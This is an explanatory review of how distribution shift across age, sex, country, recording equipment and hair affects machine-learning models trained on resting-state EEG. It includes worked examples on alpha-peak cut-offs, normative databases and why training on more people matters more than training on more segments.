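# Distribution Shift in Resting-State EEG and Other Physiological Signals: How Medical AI Performs Across Age, Sex and Population Groups

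## Why an EEG model can fail on patients unlike those it learned from

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it mainly to diagnose epilepsy and other disorders of brain function, and a neurologist normally reads the recording by eye. Researchers now also train machine-learning models to read it. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match doctors' diagnoses for a set of example recordings. A hospital can then apply the function to people without a diagnosis.

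Using an EEG model on new patients assumes that they resemble the patients it learned from. EEG signals differ with age, and to some degree with sex, country, medication and recording equipment, so a hospital can easily use a model on people who were rare in the model's training data. The model may then make more mistakes, or different ones, with no outward sign. Distribution shift is the difference between the source population, whose recordings the model learned from, and the target population, on whom doctors use it.

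### From voltages to a prediction

In a resting-state EEG, the person sits awake without a task, eyes open or closed. *Normative characterization of age-related periodic and aperiodic activity* (Leroy, Bublitz and colleagues, 2025) analysed typical hospital recordings, in which patients closed their eyes while 19 electrodes at standard positions measured the voltage 256 times a second. The researchers kept 200 seconds per patient without artefacts (voltages from movement and other sources outside the brain), or nearly a million numbers per person.

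The most noticeable pattern in a resting-state EEG recording is the alpha rhythm, a smooth wave at the back of the head that grows when the eyes close and shrinks when they open. In adults it usually runs at 8 to 12 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), according to *Seminar in Epileptology*, a teaching review for neurologists (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025).

A model rarely needs all million raw numbers. The most familiar summary is the power spectrum, which gives the signal's strength at each frequency. Researchers often sum it into bands, such as theta (about 4 to 8 Hz) and alpha (about 8 to 13 Hz). Leroy and colleagues used a program called FOOOF to separate the rhythms from the background. FOOOF models the background as a curve, 10^b / f^χ, where f is the frequency, b sets the curve's height and χ, the aperiodic exponent, sets how steeply it falls. It models the rhythms as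 bell-shaped peaks on top of this curve, and the centre of the highest peak in the alpha range is the person's alpha peak frequency.

The covariance matrix records how electrodes vary together, which separate spectra for each electrode leave out. A stretch of recording can be written as a table X with one row for each of C channels (electrodes) and one column for each of T moments. In *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders*, Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) centre each channel on zero and then compute the matrix as Σ = (1/T) X Xᵀ. Each diagonal entry measures the strength of one channel's signal, and every other entry measures how far two channels rise and fall together. With 19 channels, the matrix has 190 distinct entries, however long the recording.

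Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of adjustable settings, can also take the voltages directly. In *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, Bomatter and Gouk (2025) gave one network two-second segments from 19 channels at 100 samples a second, so each segment contained 3,800 numbers. A five-minute recording yields 150 such segments. Cutting up recordings therefore multiplies the training examples without adding patients, which matters when deciding how many people to recruit.

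The models classified recordings as normal or abnormal, patients as healthy, mildly impaired or demented, and 30-second stretches of sleep as one of five stages. In the first two tasks, the model classified each segment separately, and the majority result became the patient's classification. Other models estimate how deeply an anaesthetic has sedated someone.

### Variation within a person, between persons and between groups

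A person's EEG changes from minute to minute. *State sensitivity and five-year longitudinal stability of resting-state EEG biomarker candidates* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings with eyes closed and eyes open in 608 healthy adults. Alpha made up 45% of the signal's power at the back of the head with eyes closed and 19% with eyes open. The alpha peak frequency fell much less, from 9.95 to 9.70 Hz. Drowsiness also weakens and slows the alpha rhythm.

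People keep much of their own EEG pattern over the years. Park and colleagues had second recordings of 208 of the adults, made about five years after the first. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. It was 0.84 for alpha's share of power, 0.73 for the peak frequency and 0.67 for the aperiodic exponent.

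EEG differs more between people than between one person's sessions. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) analyzed the variance of 630 spectral features from 15 people, each recorded in four sessions over 199 days. About 70% of the variance was between people, 2% was between sessions, and the remaining 27% was residual variance at the level of single segments. The sample was small, the participants were doing a visual task, and part of the variance between people may come from the recording rather than the brain. In a plot by Lopes and colleagues, two sessions from one person also overlap heavily, while two people performing the same task form separate clusters. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists anatomy, skull thickness and each person's baseline rhythms among the causes.

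Groups differ on average, but their members overlap widely. For example, *EEG Data Quality in Large-Scale Field Studies in India and Tanzania* reports a mean alpha peak at ages 65 to 74 of 8.6 Hz in India and 9.0 Hz in Tanzania, though the Indian mean is uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

In Bomatter and Gouk's notation, X now stands for the model's input from one segment, whatever its form, and Y for the label, such as a diagnosis. Each patient i has a distribution P_i, which gives the probability of every combination of X and Y in that patient's recordings. Patients come from a population Q, so recruiting someone means drawing a whole P_i from Q, and every segment of that person's EEG then comes from that P_i. The spread inside P_i is variation within a person, and the spread of the P_i across Q is variation between people. Two groups differ when they come from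 different populations, such as a source population Q_S and a target population Q_T.

Whether Y varies within P_i depends on the task. It does in sleep staging, because one night contains all the stages. A patient's diagnosis stays fixed, as Li and colleagues point out, so every segment from that patient has the same label.

A model f has an expected error on a population. Let ℓ(f(X), Y) be 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

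R_Q(f) = E over P_i from Q [ E over (X, Y) from P_i [ ℓ(f(X), Y) ] ],

which is the average error per patient, averaged again over patients. Training lowers this quantity for Q_S, as far as the sample of patients allows. It puts no limit on the error for Q_T.

### What can shift

Pooling all the P_i in a population gives its joint distribution P(X, Y), which records how often each signal occurs together with each diagnosis. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the source, P_S(X, Y), and that of the target, P_T(X, Y). The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

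P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y),

where the bar means "given". The usual names for shifts, which Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, set out for medical models, depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a model uses the alpha peak and the patient's age, and is then applied at a second hospital with older patients. Slow peaks at high ages are more common there, but a given peak at a given age still implies the same probability of disease. A model that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would still give correct probabilities. Real models learn it well only where they had many training examples, so a model trained on only three 80-year-olds is close to guessing for other patients of that age.

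Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a dementia model might have 80% sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). In a memory clinic where 40% of patients have dementia, 73% of its flags are correct. In a screening programme where 5% have dementia, only 17% are correct, even if dementia looks the same on the EEG.

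In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same signal implies a different diagnosis. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines raise beta activity, the rhythms faster than the alpha band. Researchers have also reported raised beta in schizophrenia and attention deficit disorder. A model trained on unmedicated patients might learn to treat strong beta as a sign of illness, but on a ward where many patients take benzodiazepines, strong beta mostly reflects the drug.

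Concept shift is the hardest of these to repair. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that corrections such as reweighting the training examples or aligning the signals of two sites need some part of the relationship between X and Y to stay the same, but in concept shift the part the model learned has changed. Unlabelled recordings from the new hospital cannot show how it has changed, because on their own they give information only about P(X), not P(Y | X).

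Butler and colleagues use "concept shift" only when P(X) stays the same. They call mixtures of shift types joint shifts, and consider these more common than not in healthcare. They also warn that the statistical label may hide the cause. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital and reweighting does not help, because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Calibrating the measurements would have solved the problem. An EEG model can have the same problem when it is used with a different amplifier.

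### A worked example: flagging a slow alpha rhythm

A rule might flag "slowing" whenever a person's alpha peak is below 8.5 Hz. There is a good clinical reason to look for slowing, which *The use of electroencephalography in neurodegenerative disease and its utility in dementia* ranks among the most reproducible EEG signs of dementia progression. The cut-off also has a precedent in a 2011 study by Klassen and colleagues, listed in the review *Quantitative EEG and Cognitive Decline in Parkinson's Disease*. Among 106 Parkinson's patients without dementia, those whose background rhythm was below 8.5 Hz went on to develop dementia at 13 times the rate of the others.

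In this illustrative population, healthy peaks average 10.0 Hz at age 20, and the average falls by 0.015 Hz a year. Peaks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 Hz at every age. At age 20, the 8.5 Hz cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the rule flags about 7% of healthy people. By age 80, the average has dropped to 9.1 Hz, the cut-off is only 0.6 standard deviations below it, and the rule flags about 27% of healthy people.

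Suppose also that the disease lowers the peak by 1.5 Hz at every age and that 20% of patients at each age have it. The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule, which weighs how common a peak of 8.5 Hz is among the ill against how common it is among the healthy.

| Age | Average healthy peak | Healthy people flagged | Ill people missed | Chance of illness at a peak of 8.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
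| 20 | 10.0 Hz | 7% | 50% | 44% |
| 50 | 9.55 Hz | 15% | 33% | 28% |
| 80 | 9.1 Hz | 27% | 18% | 17% |

The assumed slope is the one Leroy and colleagues measured, and the assumed standard deviation is close to the 1.06 Hz that remains after modelling age in *The two decades brainclinics research archive for insights in neurophysiology (TDBRAIN) database*. The slope is the less certain of the two. Pérez-Elvira, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Age-Adjusted Model of Individual Alpha Peak Frequency*, found a fall of 0.054 Hz a year in 81 healthy people aged 52 to 87. If their fitted line is right, the rule would flag roughly 35% of healthy 80-year-olds. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues write that alpha peak frequency usually does not fall in neurotypical ageing, although their reference averages drop from 9.9 Hz at ages 16 to 50 to 9.1 Hz above 51.

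This can happen even when age explains little of the variation between people. In the TDBRAIN data, age explained only 4%. But a fixed cut-off sits in the tail of the bell curve, where a modest shift in the average multiplies the number of people on the wrong side.

Now compare two clinics that draw on this same illustrative population. At clinic A, 80% of the patients are 20 years old and 20% are 80. Clinic B has the reverse mix. If a model receives both peak and age, one function, P(ill | peak, age), is correct at both clinics. Only the mix of inputs differs, so this is covariate shift. Take age away, and the model has to learn

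P(ill | peak) = Σ over ages a of P(ill | peak, a) × P(a | peak).

The first factor is the same everywhere. The second, the probability that someone with this peak has age a, depends on who attends the clinic. For a peak of 8.5 Hz, the sum is 35% at clinic A and 20% at clinic B, even though the disease acts identically and is equally common at both. Leaving out age has turned a difference in signals into concept shift, so the same signal corresponds to a different risk at each clinic.

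Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, analyze the general case, where two hospitals have the same subgroups in different proportions and no one has recorded which patients belong to which. Neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) is then the same at both hospitals, and a model that relies on the source hospital's P(Y | X) has an error at the target hospital that training on more source patients cannot remove. This happens only when the unrecorded variable changes what a signal means, as age does here and as medication or drowsiness can.

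Human readers already allow for some of this. The reporting standard *Standardized Computer-based Organized Reporting of EEG* has neurologists judge the alpha rhythm in light of the patient's age and state of consciousness. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues give an accepted normal range for people over 51 that extends down to 7.3 Hz, far below the rule's cut-off. Pérez-Elvira and colleagues also argue for age-adjusted references instead of a single threshold.

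Setting the cut-off 1.5 Hz below the average for each age would keep the false alarm rate at 7% across ages, but it would miss half of the ill 80-year-olds, compared with 18% under the fixed rule.

### What the errors cost patients

Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues consider labelling normal EEG findings as abnormal both more common and more problematic than failing to recognise epilepsy, because it often leads to unnecessary and harmful treatment that can take years to undo. In the worked example, these false alarms fall on older patients, while the missed cases fall on younger ones, and a 20-year-old with the disease has a 50% chance of being missed. *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, lists misdiagnosis, delayed treatment and inappropriate clinical decisions as consequences of unstable EEG measures.

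When an EEG model guides drug dosing, its errors can lead to the wrong dose. If an anaesthesia monitor overestimates how awake a patient is, an anaesthetist who follows it will give too much anaesthetic. Underestimating it risks leaving the patient aware during surgery.

Such errors can also add to existing disadvantage. Butler and colleagues note that demographic differences between training and use can make diagnoses less accurate for people who already struggle to get care. These errors often don't show up in an overall accuracy figure. In a test group with nine 20-year-olds for every 80-year-old, the rule above would have an overall false-alarm rate of about 9%, which is close to the rate among the young and a third of the rate among the old.

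## How resting EEG differs with age, sex, country and hair

### Age, from infancy to old age

Age has a larger and better documented effect on the resting EEG than sex, country or hair, and the EEG changes fastest at the start of life.

Wilkinson, Yankowitz and colleagues (2024) collected 1,335 recordings from 592 healthy infants aged 2 to 44 months for *Developmental trajectories of EEG aperiodic and periodic components in children*. At two to four months, 69% of the infants had two peaks between 4 and 12 Hz, one near 5.5 Hz and one near 9.5 Hz. By six months, 15% had both. Most had lost the faster one, and the average peak was at 6.3 Hz. The peak's frequency then rose, and earlier studies put it at 8 Hz by the age of two and 10 Hz by adolescence. The aperiodic background grew steeper over the first year, whereas in later childhood it flattens. A model trained on schoolchildren to associate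 a steeper background with a younger brain would therefore rank a one-year-old as younger than a two-month-old.

In a pool of 1,966 people aged 5 to 97, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lifespan brain age prediction based on multiple EEG oscillatory features*, found a turning point at about age 18. Before then, the aperiodic exponent fell quickly and the peak frequency rose quickly, and afterwards both declined slowly. The Cuban norms published by Bosch-Bayard, Galan and colleagues (2020) in *Resting State Healthy EEG* show the same pattern. The alpha peak averaged about 9 Hz at ages 5 to 7, about 10.5 Hz at ages 20 to 25, and about 9 Hz again at ages 60 to 80. By these norms, a 9 Hz peak is ordinary at age 6 or 70 but slow at 25. However, those averages come from only 15, 9 and 35 people, and the two results are not independent because Hu's pool includes the Cuban recordings.

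The adult slope of −0.015 Hz a year in the last section's worked example came from 532 patients aged 8 to 92 at a German university hospital. In the same patients, Leroy and colleagues found that the aperiodic exponent fell by 0.003 to 0.004 a year, or about 0.2 between the ages of 20 and 80. The height of the alpha peak above the background did not change consistently with age. Among the adults Park and colleagues studied, the exponent averaged 1.29 with eyes closed and 1.51 with eyes open, so opening the eyes raises it about as much as sixty years of ageing lowers it. If a hospital recorded its older patients with eyes open and its younger ones with eyes closed, its data could show no effect of age on the exponent.

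Leroy's slope may be too shallow. Neurologists had already excluded every recording with abnormal slowing, which probably removed some of the older patients with the slowest peaks. The researchers also fitted one straight line from age 8 to 92, although the peak speeds up until about age 18. This matters less because few of the patients were children. Either problem could help explain why Pérez-Elvira and colleagues found a decline more than three times as steep in people over 52. Both studies compared different people at different ages, so neither can separate ageing from differences between generations.

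Age is also much easier to predict from EEG in children than in older adults. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict age from spectral measures. Its predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in age among people aged 5 to 18, but only 25% among those over 60.

### Why fixed frequency bands mistake a shifted peak for lost power

Many EEG studies and models use the total power in fixed bands, which is misleading when a rhythm's frequency changes. Suppose the alpha band runs from 8 to 12 Hz and a person's alpha power forms a bell curve around its peak, with a standard deviation of 1 Hz. With the peak at 10 Hz, the band contains 95% of the rhythm's power. If the peak slows to 8.5 Hz but the rhythm stays as strong, the band contains only 69%, and the other 31% falls below 8 Hz and counts as theta. Someone comparing band totals would report that the person had lost more than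 a quarter of their alpha power and gained theta.

A flatter background also changes the total power in each band. In the formula 10^b / f^χ from the last section, the height b did not change significantly with age in Leroy's patients. If b stays the same and the exponent χ drops by 0.2, the background becomes 1.6 times as strong at 10 Hz and 1.8 times as strong at 20 Hz. The beta band gains power even in a person with no beta rhythm. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that beta's share of total power rises throughout life.

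Leroy and colleagues conclude that the flatter background and the shift towards theta account for most of the age difference in alpha power, and that a weaker alpha rhythm accounts for little of it. Doctors also look for a shift of power from alpha to theta in dementia, so a model trained on band totals could learn to treat normal ageing as disease.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by fitting each person's peak separately. Leroy and colleagues did this, but they still had to decide where alpha begins. They searched for the peak between 7 and 12 Hz, while Hu and colleagues set the alpha band at 8 to 12 Hz, so a 7.5 Hz rhythm is alpha in the first study and theta in the second.

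### Normative databases and age-adjusted scores

A normative database is a collection of recordings from healthy people, which lets a clinician compare a patient with others of the same age. From it, researchers estimate the average μ(a) and the standard deviation σ(a) of a measure at each age a. A new patient's value x then becomes a z-score:

z = (x − μ(a)) / σ(a).

In the illustrative population of the last section, an alpha peak of 8.5 Hz has a z-score of −1.5 at age 20 and −0.6 at age 80. Mallus, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the method with paediatricians' growth charts in their review, *From early to contemporary normative modeling*. They stress that an extreme score is not a diagnosis and shows only that the person is unusual compared with the reference group.

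Early databases grouped people into age bands, each with its own average. Ko, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantitative Electroencephalogram Standardization* that two people aged 49.9 and 50.1 could then get quite different scores for the same EEG. Their model fits a smooth curve over age instead. Newer models also let the spread around the curve change with age.

The scores depend heavily on who is in the reference group. The Cuban team drew a quasi-random sample of Havana residents between 1988 and 1990, rejected about 65% on health grounds and kept 211. Ko and colleagues kept 1,289 of 1,797 Koreans. NeuroGuide, a database registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, began with 625 healthy people, of whom 71.4% were White, 24.2% Black and 3.2% Asian, according to *The Resting State of Taiwan EEG Normative Database*. Strict health screening tends to narrow the range of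 reference values, which makes ordinary people with minor complaints look more unusual than they are. Mallus and colleagues criticise early databases for relying on "super-healthy" groups.

A database can also have the wrong average for a particular population. If healthy people in one country had alpha peaks 0.4 Hz slower than the database's norm for their age, with a standard deviation of 1 Hz, a cut-off at z = −1.5 would flag 14% of them instead of the expected 7%. Gaps in the age range are another problem. Hu and colleagues had 1,628 people left after removing outliers, but only 53 were between 46 and 60, so estimates for those ages rely heavily on the curve's shape on either side.

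### Sex: small differences that a model can add up

In the Cuban paper, Bosch-Bayard and colleagues write, "No sex or cultural differences were found, only a strong dependence" of the spectra on age. They were summarising earlier studies, which they cited to argue that one country's norms can serve another. They did not test the claim on their own 211 people.

Several groups have trained models to identify a person's sex from EEG. A network by van Putten and colleagues (2018) was right for 81% of people in a collection of 1,308 clinical recordings. Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023), in *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, also reached 81%, in 142 test patients. Darvishi-Bayazi, Ghaemi and colleagues, in *Dance of the Neurons*, trained networks on three large collections and got between 60% and 80%. Their best result when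 training and testing on different collections was 79%, but this was an easy test because the test collection is a subset of the larger training collection. Accuracy was lowest when they trained on the American hospital data and tested on a collection from elsewhere, or the reverse.

Both findings can be true, because a model can combine many differences that are each too small to notice. Suppose men and women differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 40 independent measures. Any one measure identifies sex correctly in 54% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Together, the measures separate the groups by 0.2 × √40, or about 1.3 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 74%. With 105 men and 106 women, as in the Cuban sample, a conventional test of a single measure would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 70% of the time.

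Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Sex From EEG*, recorded 134 patients with depression and calculated beta's share of total power, averaged over 19 electrodes. Women had a higher share. This measure alone gave an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random woman above a random man) of 0.72 before treatment and 0.74 after it. If both groups follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.72 means that their averages lie about 0.8 standard deviations apart and that roughly two thirds of the curves overlap. A model given all 19 electrodes separately did no better on patients it had not seen, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.72, which suggests that the electrodes carried mostly the same information.

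Jochmann and colleagues tested which features of the EEG their network used. No frequency band stood out, which fits poorly with the emphasis on beta. They then scrambled the order of the time points in each segment, which destroys every rhythm but keeps the pattern of voltages across the scalp at each moment. The network was still 68% accurate. When they instead shifted each channel in time by a random amount of up to 200 milliseconds, which keeps the rhythms but breaks that pattern, accuracy fell to 61%, which could be due to chance. The network therefore relied mainly on how the voltage was distributed over the head.

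That distribution need not come from the brain, because head shape, skull thickness and electrical signals from muscles and the heart also affect it. After Jochmann and colleagues filtered out heart and eye signals, accuracy dropped from 78% to 74%, so the network had been getting some of its information from those sources. Their filter did not target muscle, and clenching the jaw or raising the eyebrows produces voltages much larger than those of the brain. *Single channel approach for filtering electroencephalographic signals strongly contaminated with facial electromyography* maps this contamination in ten people. The jaw muscle contributed most, and the pattern over the scalp differed from person to person, perhaps because of anatomy. If men and women differ on average in the size or tension of these muscles, a network could use that difference, particularly in the beta band and above,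 where muscle signals are strong. But muscle is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jochmann's network did as well with frequencies below 14 Hz as with higher ones, where muscle activity should have helped it most.

Examining the features the networks learned has not settled the question. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) reports that the EEG segments most strongly activating a sex classifier did not always look like plausible brain activity.

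Ko and colleagues argue for separate male and female norms. In their Korean data, sex differences were almost negligible across all ages but visible within narrower age ranges. The evidence is thin. They compared male and female theta power in 170 people aged 15 to 20 and in 176 aged 20 to 40, and the sex differences appeared in different brain regions in each age group. They mapped every region with a p-value up to 0.1, a threshold at which some regions will appear by chance. Ko and colleagues work for iMediSync, the company whose analysis platform they used.

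For a diagnostic model, where the sex signal comes from matters less than whether sex is correlated with the disease. Alzheimer's disease and depression are more common in women and Parkinson's disease in men, so a network could raise its score by recognising sex. One of the datasets that Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues used had twice as many men as women, but abnormal recordings were equally common in both. Sex therefore didn't help predict the diagnosis, and a model detected abnormal recordings about equally well in men and women.

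### Country, and the equipment that comes with it

The largest attempt to build norms across countries is *Harmonized-Multinational qEEG Norms (HarMNqEEG)* (2022). *Back to the Future of qEEG* (Bosch-Bayard, Guerrero-Sauzameda and colleagues, 2026), which reused its data, describes 1,564 healthy people aged 5 to 97 from Cuba, China, Malaysia, Russia, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Colombia and the United States. The recordings came from 14 studies and 12 EEG systems. Sites shared cross-spectral matrices rather than voltages. A cross-spectral matrix is like a covariance matrix calculated separately for each frequency.

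Pooling nine countries does not by itself reveal how their people differ. Suppose the logarithm of a person's power at some frequency is

log power = effect of age + effect of country + effect of equipment + individual variation.

If each country uses different equipment, the data show only the combined effect of country and equipment. To separate the two effects, researchers need data from the same system in several countries, several systems in one country, or the same people recorded on two systems. HarMNqEEG has little such data. If each of its 14 studies used a single system, at most four of them shared a system with another study.

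Some sites also chose clean stretches of EEG by eye while others used software, and each method can bias the spectrum differently. The Cuban recordings date from 1988 to 1990, when storage was so limited that the team kept only the spectra, up to about 19 Hz. Hu and colleagues had to cut the multinational data they used at that frequency, so work on this pool cannot compare countries in the upper beta range. Statistical methods can remove the combined effect of a site, but they also remove any real difference between countries unless the study design makes it possible to separate the two.

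*Brain health in diverse settings* (2024) examined which personal characteristics best predict resting EEG in 1,298 people from the global north and south, 725 of whom had also taken cognitive tests. Age and cognition had the most influence on the EEG, and sex and education had less. Older people, people with poorer cognition and men had less alpha power, and older and less educated people had less integrated brain networks. These effects appeared even though centres used different recording methods, so equipment is less likely to have produced them.

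The ranking suggests that two national samples can differ simply because one is older, has had less schooling or has more undiagnosed cognitive decline. Anyone who compares countries without accounting for these characteristics will attribute their effects to nationality. The ranking does not show that country is unimportant, since the researchers did not rank country as a predictor.

### Hair, head coverings and who is missing from the data

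An EEG electrode has to make contact with the scalp, usually through gel or salt water. Impedance measures how strongly that contact resists current. When impedance is high, interference from mains electricity and movement grows relative to the brain's signal, which is only some millionths of a volt. Adams, Scott and colleagues, who have collected more than 2,000 recordings from children in mostly Black and Latinx families, write in *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity* (2024) that dense or tightly curled hair and raised styles hold the cap away from the head, and that oils and conditioners raise the impedance.

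Some EEG studies exclude volunteers because of their hair. For *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation*, Cruse, Razaie and colleagues (2026) at the University of Birmingham in England checked 76 EEG studies advertised to volunteers. They found that 42 named hair texture as a reason for exclusion, with wording such as "No afro/thick hair". They argue that texture is the wrong criterion, since cornrows, for instance, can leave enough scalp exposed for a good recording. In their survey of 200 students, about half of the White respondents had taken part in an EEG study, compared with 5 of 24 Black respondents.

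Some people decline EEG recordings because of their hairstyle or head covering. A child's braids can cost $50 to $200 and last for weeks, and a recording may require undoing them and washing the hair twice. Muslim women who wear a hijab do not uncover their hair in front of men, and about half of the junior researchers who run EEG sessions are men. Cruse and colleagues recommend that laboratories employ a trained woman to fit the cap. In their survey, 20 of 37 women who wore a hijab had taken part in an EEG study, but the researchers had advertised for people with such experience, so the figure is weak evidence about hijab wearers in general.

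These exclusions add to broader causes of unrepresentative samples, such as distrust of medical research and the location of laboratories. A systematic review of 700 articles found that 78% of EEG participants were White and that most came from North America and Western Europe. Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*.

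If one group's hair makes electrode contact worse, that group's recordings will be noisier, and researchers may mistake the noise for a difference between brains. A model could also learn to associate noise with that group and then use it as a clue to whatever diagnosis is more common there.

Fakorede and colleagues tested whether better equipment and procedures can close the gap. They compared 17 White adults with 17 adults from under-represented groups (nine Black, six Asian, one Hispanic and one of mixed background), matched for age and sex. They planned hairstyles with participants beforehand and used eight dry electrodes with flexible prongs that part the hair, placed mainly along the midline of the head. Participants listened to 50 sounds and pressed a button for some of them, once sitting and once standing.

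The team measured the precision of the P3, a change in voltage roughly a third of a second after a sound. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than a margin chosen in advance, because an ordinary significance test cannot show that groups are equivalent. Precision was equivalent in 16 of 18 comparisons, and in 15 of 18 when they limited the under-represented group to its nine members with textured hair. The groups lost similar shares of data, 8.3% and 9.9%.

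The result is encouraging but limited. For the size of the P3, the equivalence margin was 1.64 microvolts, the middle of the published range for measurement error. One group's error could therefore be 50% larger than the other's and still count as equivalent. There were also no electrodes on the sides of the head, where hair is often thickest.

More importantly for resting EEG, the P3 is an evoked response, which researchers obtain by averaging many stretches of EEG that all begin with a sound. Noise unrelated to the sounds tends to cancel in the average. It does not cancel in a resting spectrum, because averaging the power of many segments makes the estimate more stable but leaves the noise's power in it. Equivalent P3 precision therefore does not guarantee equivalent alpha power or aperiodic exponents.

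### Differences between groups against the spread within them

The five-year stability figures in the last section need some caution, because a few people whose values stay extreme can make a measure look more stable than it is for everyone else. Park and colleagues found a stability of 0.77 for the theta/beta ratio, which researchers use in studies of attention, but this fell to 0.59 when they left out 36 people with extreme values.

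Differences in the alpha peak between groups and changes within a person can be measured on one scale, the standard deviation between people of the same age, which is about 1.06 Hz in TDBRAIN (see the last section). The table's rows for individuals give the standard deviation of the difference between two recordings. For one person recorded twice, this is about 0.7 times the standard deviation between people, calculated as √(2 × (1 − 0.73)), where 0.73 is the alpha peak's five-year stability. For two people of the same age, it is √2, or about 1.4 times.

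| Comparison | Measure | Size of difference | In standard deviations between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at age 20 and at age 80 | Alpha peak | 0.9 Hz | 0.85 |
| Average in India and in Tanzania, ages 65 to 74 | Alpha peak | 0.4 Hz, possibly chance | 0.4 |
| Average with eyes closed and with eyes open | Alpha peak | 0.24 Hz | 0.2 |
| Average of women and of men with depression | Beta's share of power | AUROC 0.72 | 0.8 |
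| One person, five years apart | Alpha peak | 0.8 Hz | 0.7 |
| Two people of the same age | Alpha peak | 1.5 Hz | 1.4 |

The alpha peaks of two people of the same age typically differ by more than the average peaks of 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds do. Age therefore predicts a person's alpha peak only roughly, and the peak predicts their age, sex or country even less well. But as the worked example showed, even a modest shift in the average can greatly affect the results of a fixed cut-off.

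The table also suggests that a patient's earlier recording, where one exists, is a closer reference than the average for their age. A patient's alpha peak typically lies about 0.8 Hz from where it was five years earlier, compared with about 1.06 Hz from the age average.

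## Choosing the patients to train and test on

### Why people count for more than segments

An hour of resting EEG contains 1,800 two-second segments, but they all come from the same brain and skull, recorded on one day with one machine. A model's performance on new patients therefore depends largely on how many people it was trained on.

The effect is easiest to see in a test. Suppose a model's error rate varies from person to person with a standard deviation of τ, and results for single segments scatter around each person's own rate with a standard deviation of σ. The average error over n people with m segments each then has a variance of

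τ²/n + σ²/(mn).

Cutting the recordings into more segments shrinks only the σ² term.

Training follows a similar pattern. A model usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new people. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) proved an upper limit on this gap for data from n sources with m examples each. The limit is higher for more flexible models, those that could fit even random labels. For common types of model, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√(mn). Bomatter and Gouk apply this result to EEG, treating each participant as a source.

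| People (n) | Segments each (m) | Total segments | 1/√n | 1/√(mn) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 320 | 8,000 | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.211 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.061 |
| 25 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

With 8,000 segments in both cases, the sum is about three and a half times as large for 25 people as for 400. Even 400 people with one segment each do better than 25 people with unlimited recordings.

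The formula leaves out constants and gives only an upper limit on the gap, so these sums are not error rates. If people differ little in the ways that matter for a task, the 1/√n part may be small in practice. The theorem assumes that the training participants are a random sample of the population in which doctors will use the model. Participants may differ from each other in any way, including by concept shift. But if all 400 attended one memory clinic, the theorem's guarantee does not cover patients elsewhere.

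### Varying people and segments separately

Bomatter and Gouk tested how far this holds for real EEG, using three collections with more than 1,000 people each. TUAB, from Temple University Hospital in the United States, has over 2,300 patients, and its "normal" and "abnormal" labels come from neurologists' reports. They used 1,122 people from CAUEEG, a collection from Chung-Ang University Hospital in South Korea, each with a diagnosis of normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The third collection, from a 2018 PhysioNet challenge, has overnight recordings with a sleep stage labelled for every 30 seconds.

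The researchers trained three quite different models. TCN slides filters along the voltages, mAtt works with covariance matrices, and LaBraM is a much larger transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They first set aside validation and test participants, then drew training sets at random from the remaining people, varying the number of people and the number of segments per person independently. They made up to 25 random draws for each combination and always tested on the same people.

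With 40 segments per person, accuracy rose strongly on all three tasks as the training set grew from 25 people to several hundred, and then began to level off. The researchers estimate that, at the top of the range, recruiting another 1,600 people would add about one percentage point to accuracy. Few EEG studies include even several hundred people. The researchers cite a 2019 review of 154 deep-learning studies, in which half of the data sets had fewer than 13 people and only six had more than 250.

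For detecting abnormal EEGs and dementia, the number of people in the training set mattered most. Adding segments from the same people barely helped TCN, but spreading the same number of segments over more people clearly did. For sleep staging, training on 25 people with the maximum number of segments from each worked as well as training on 400 people with 5 segments each. More people and longer recordings both helped.

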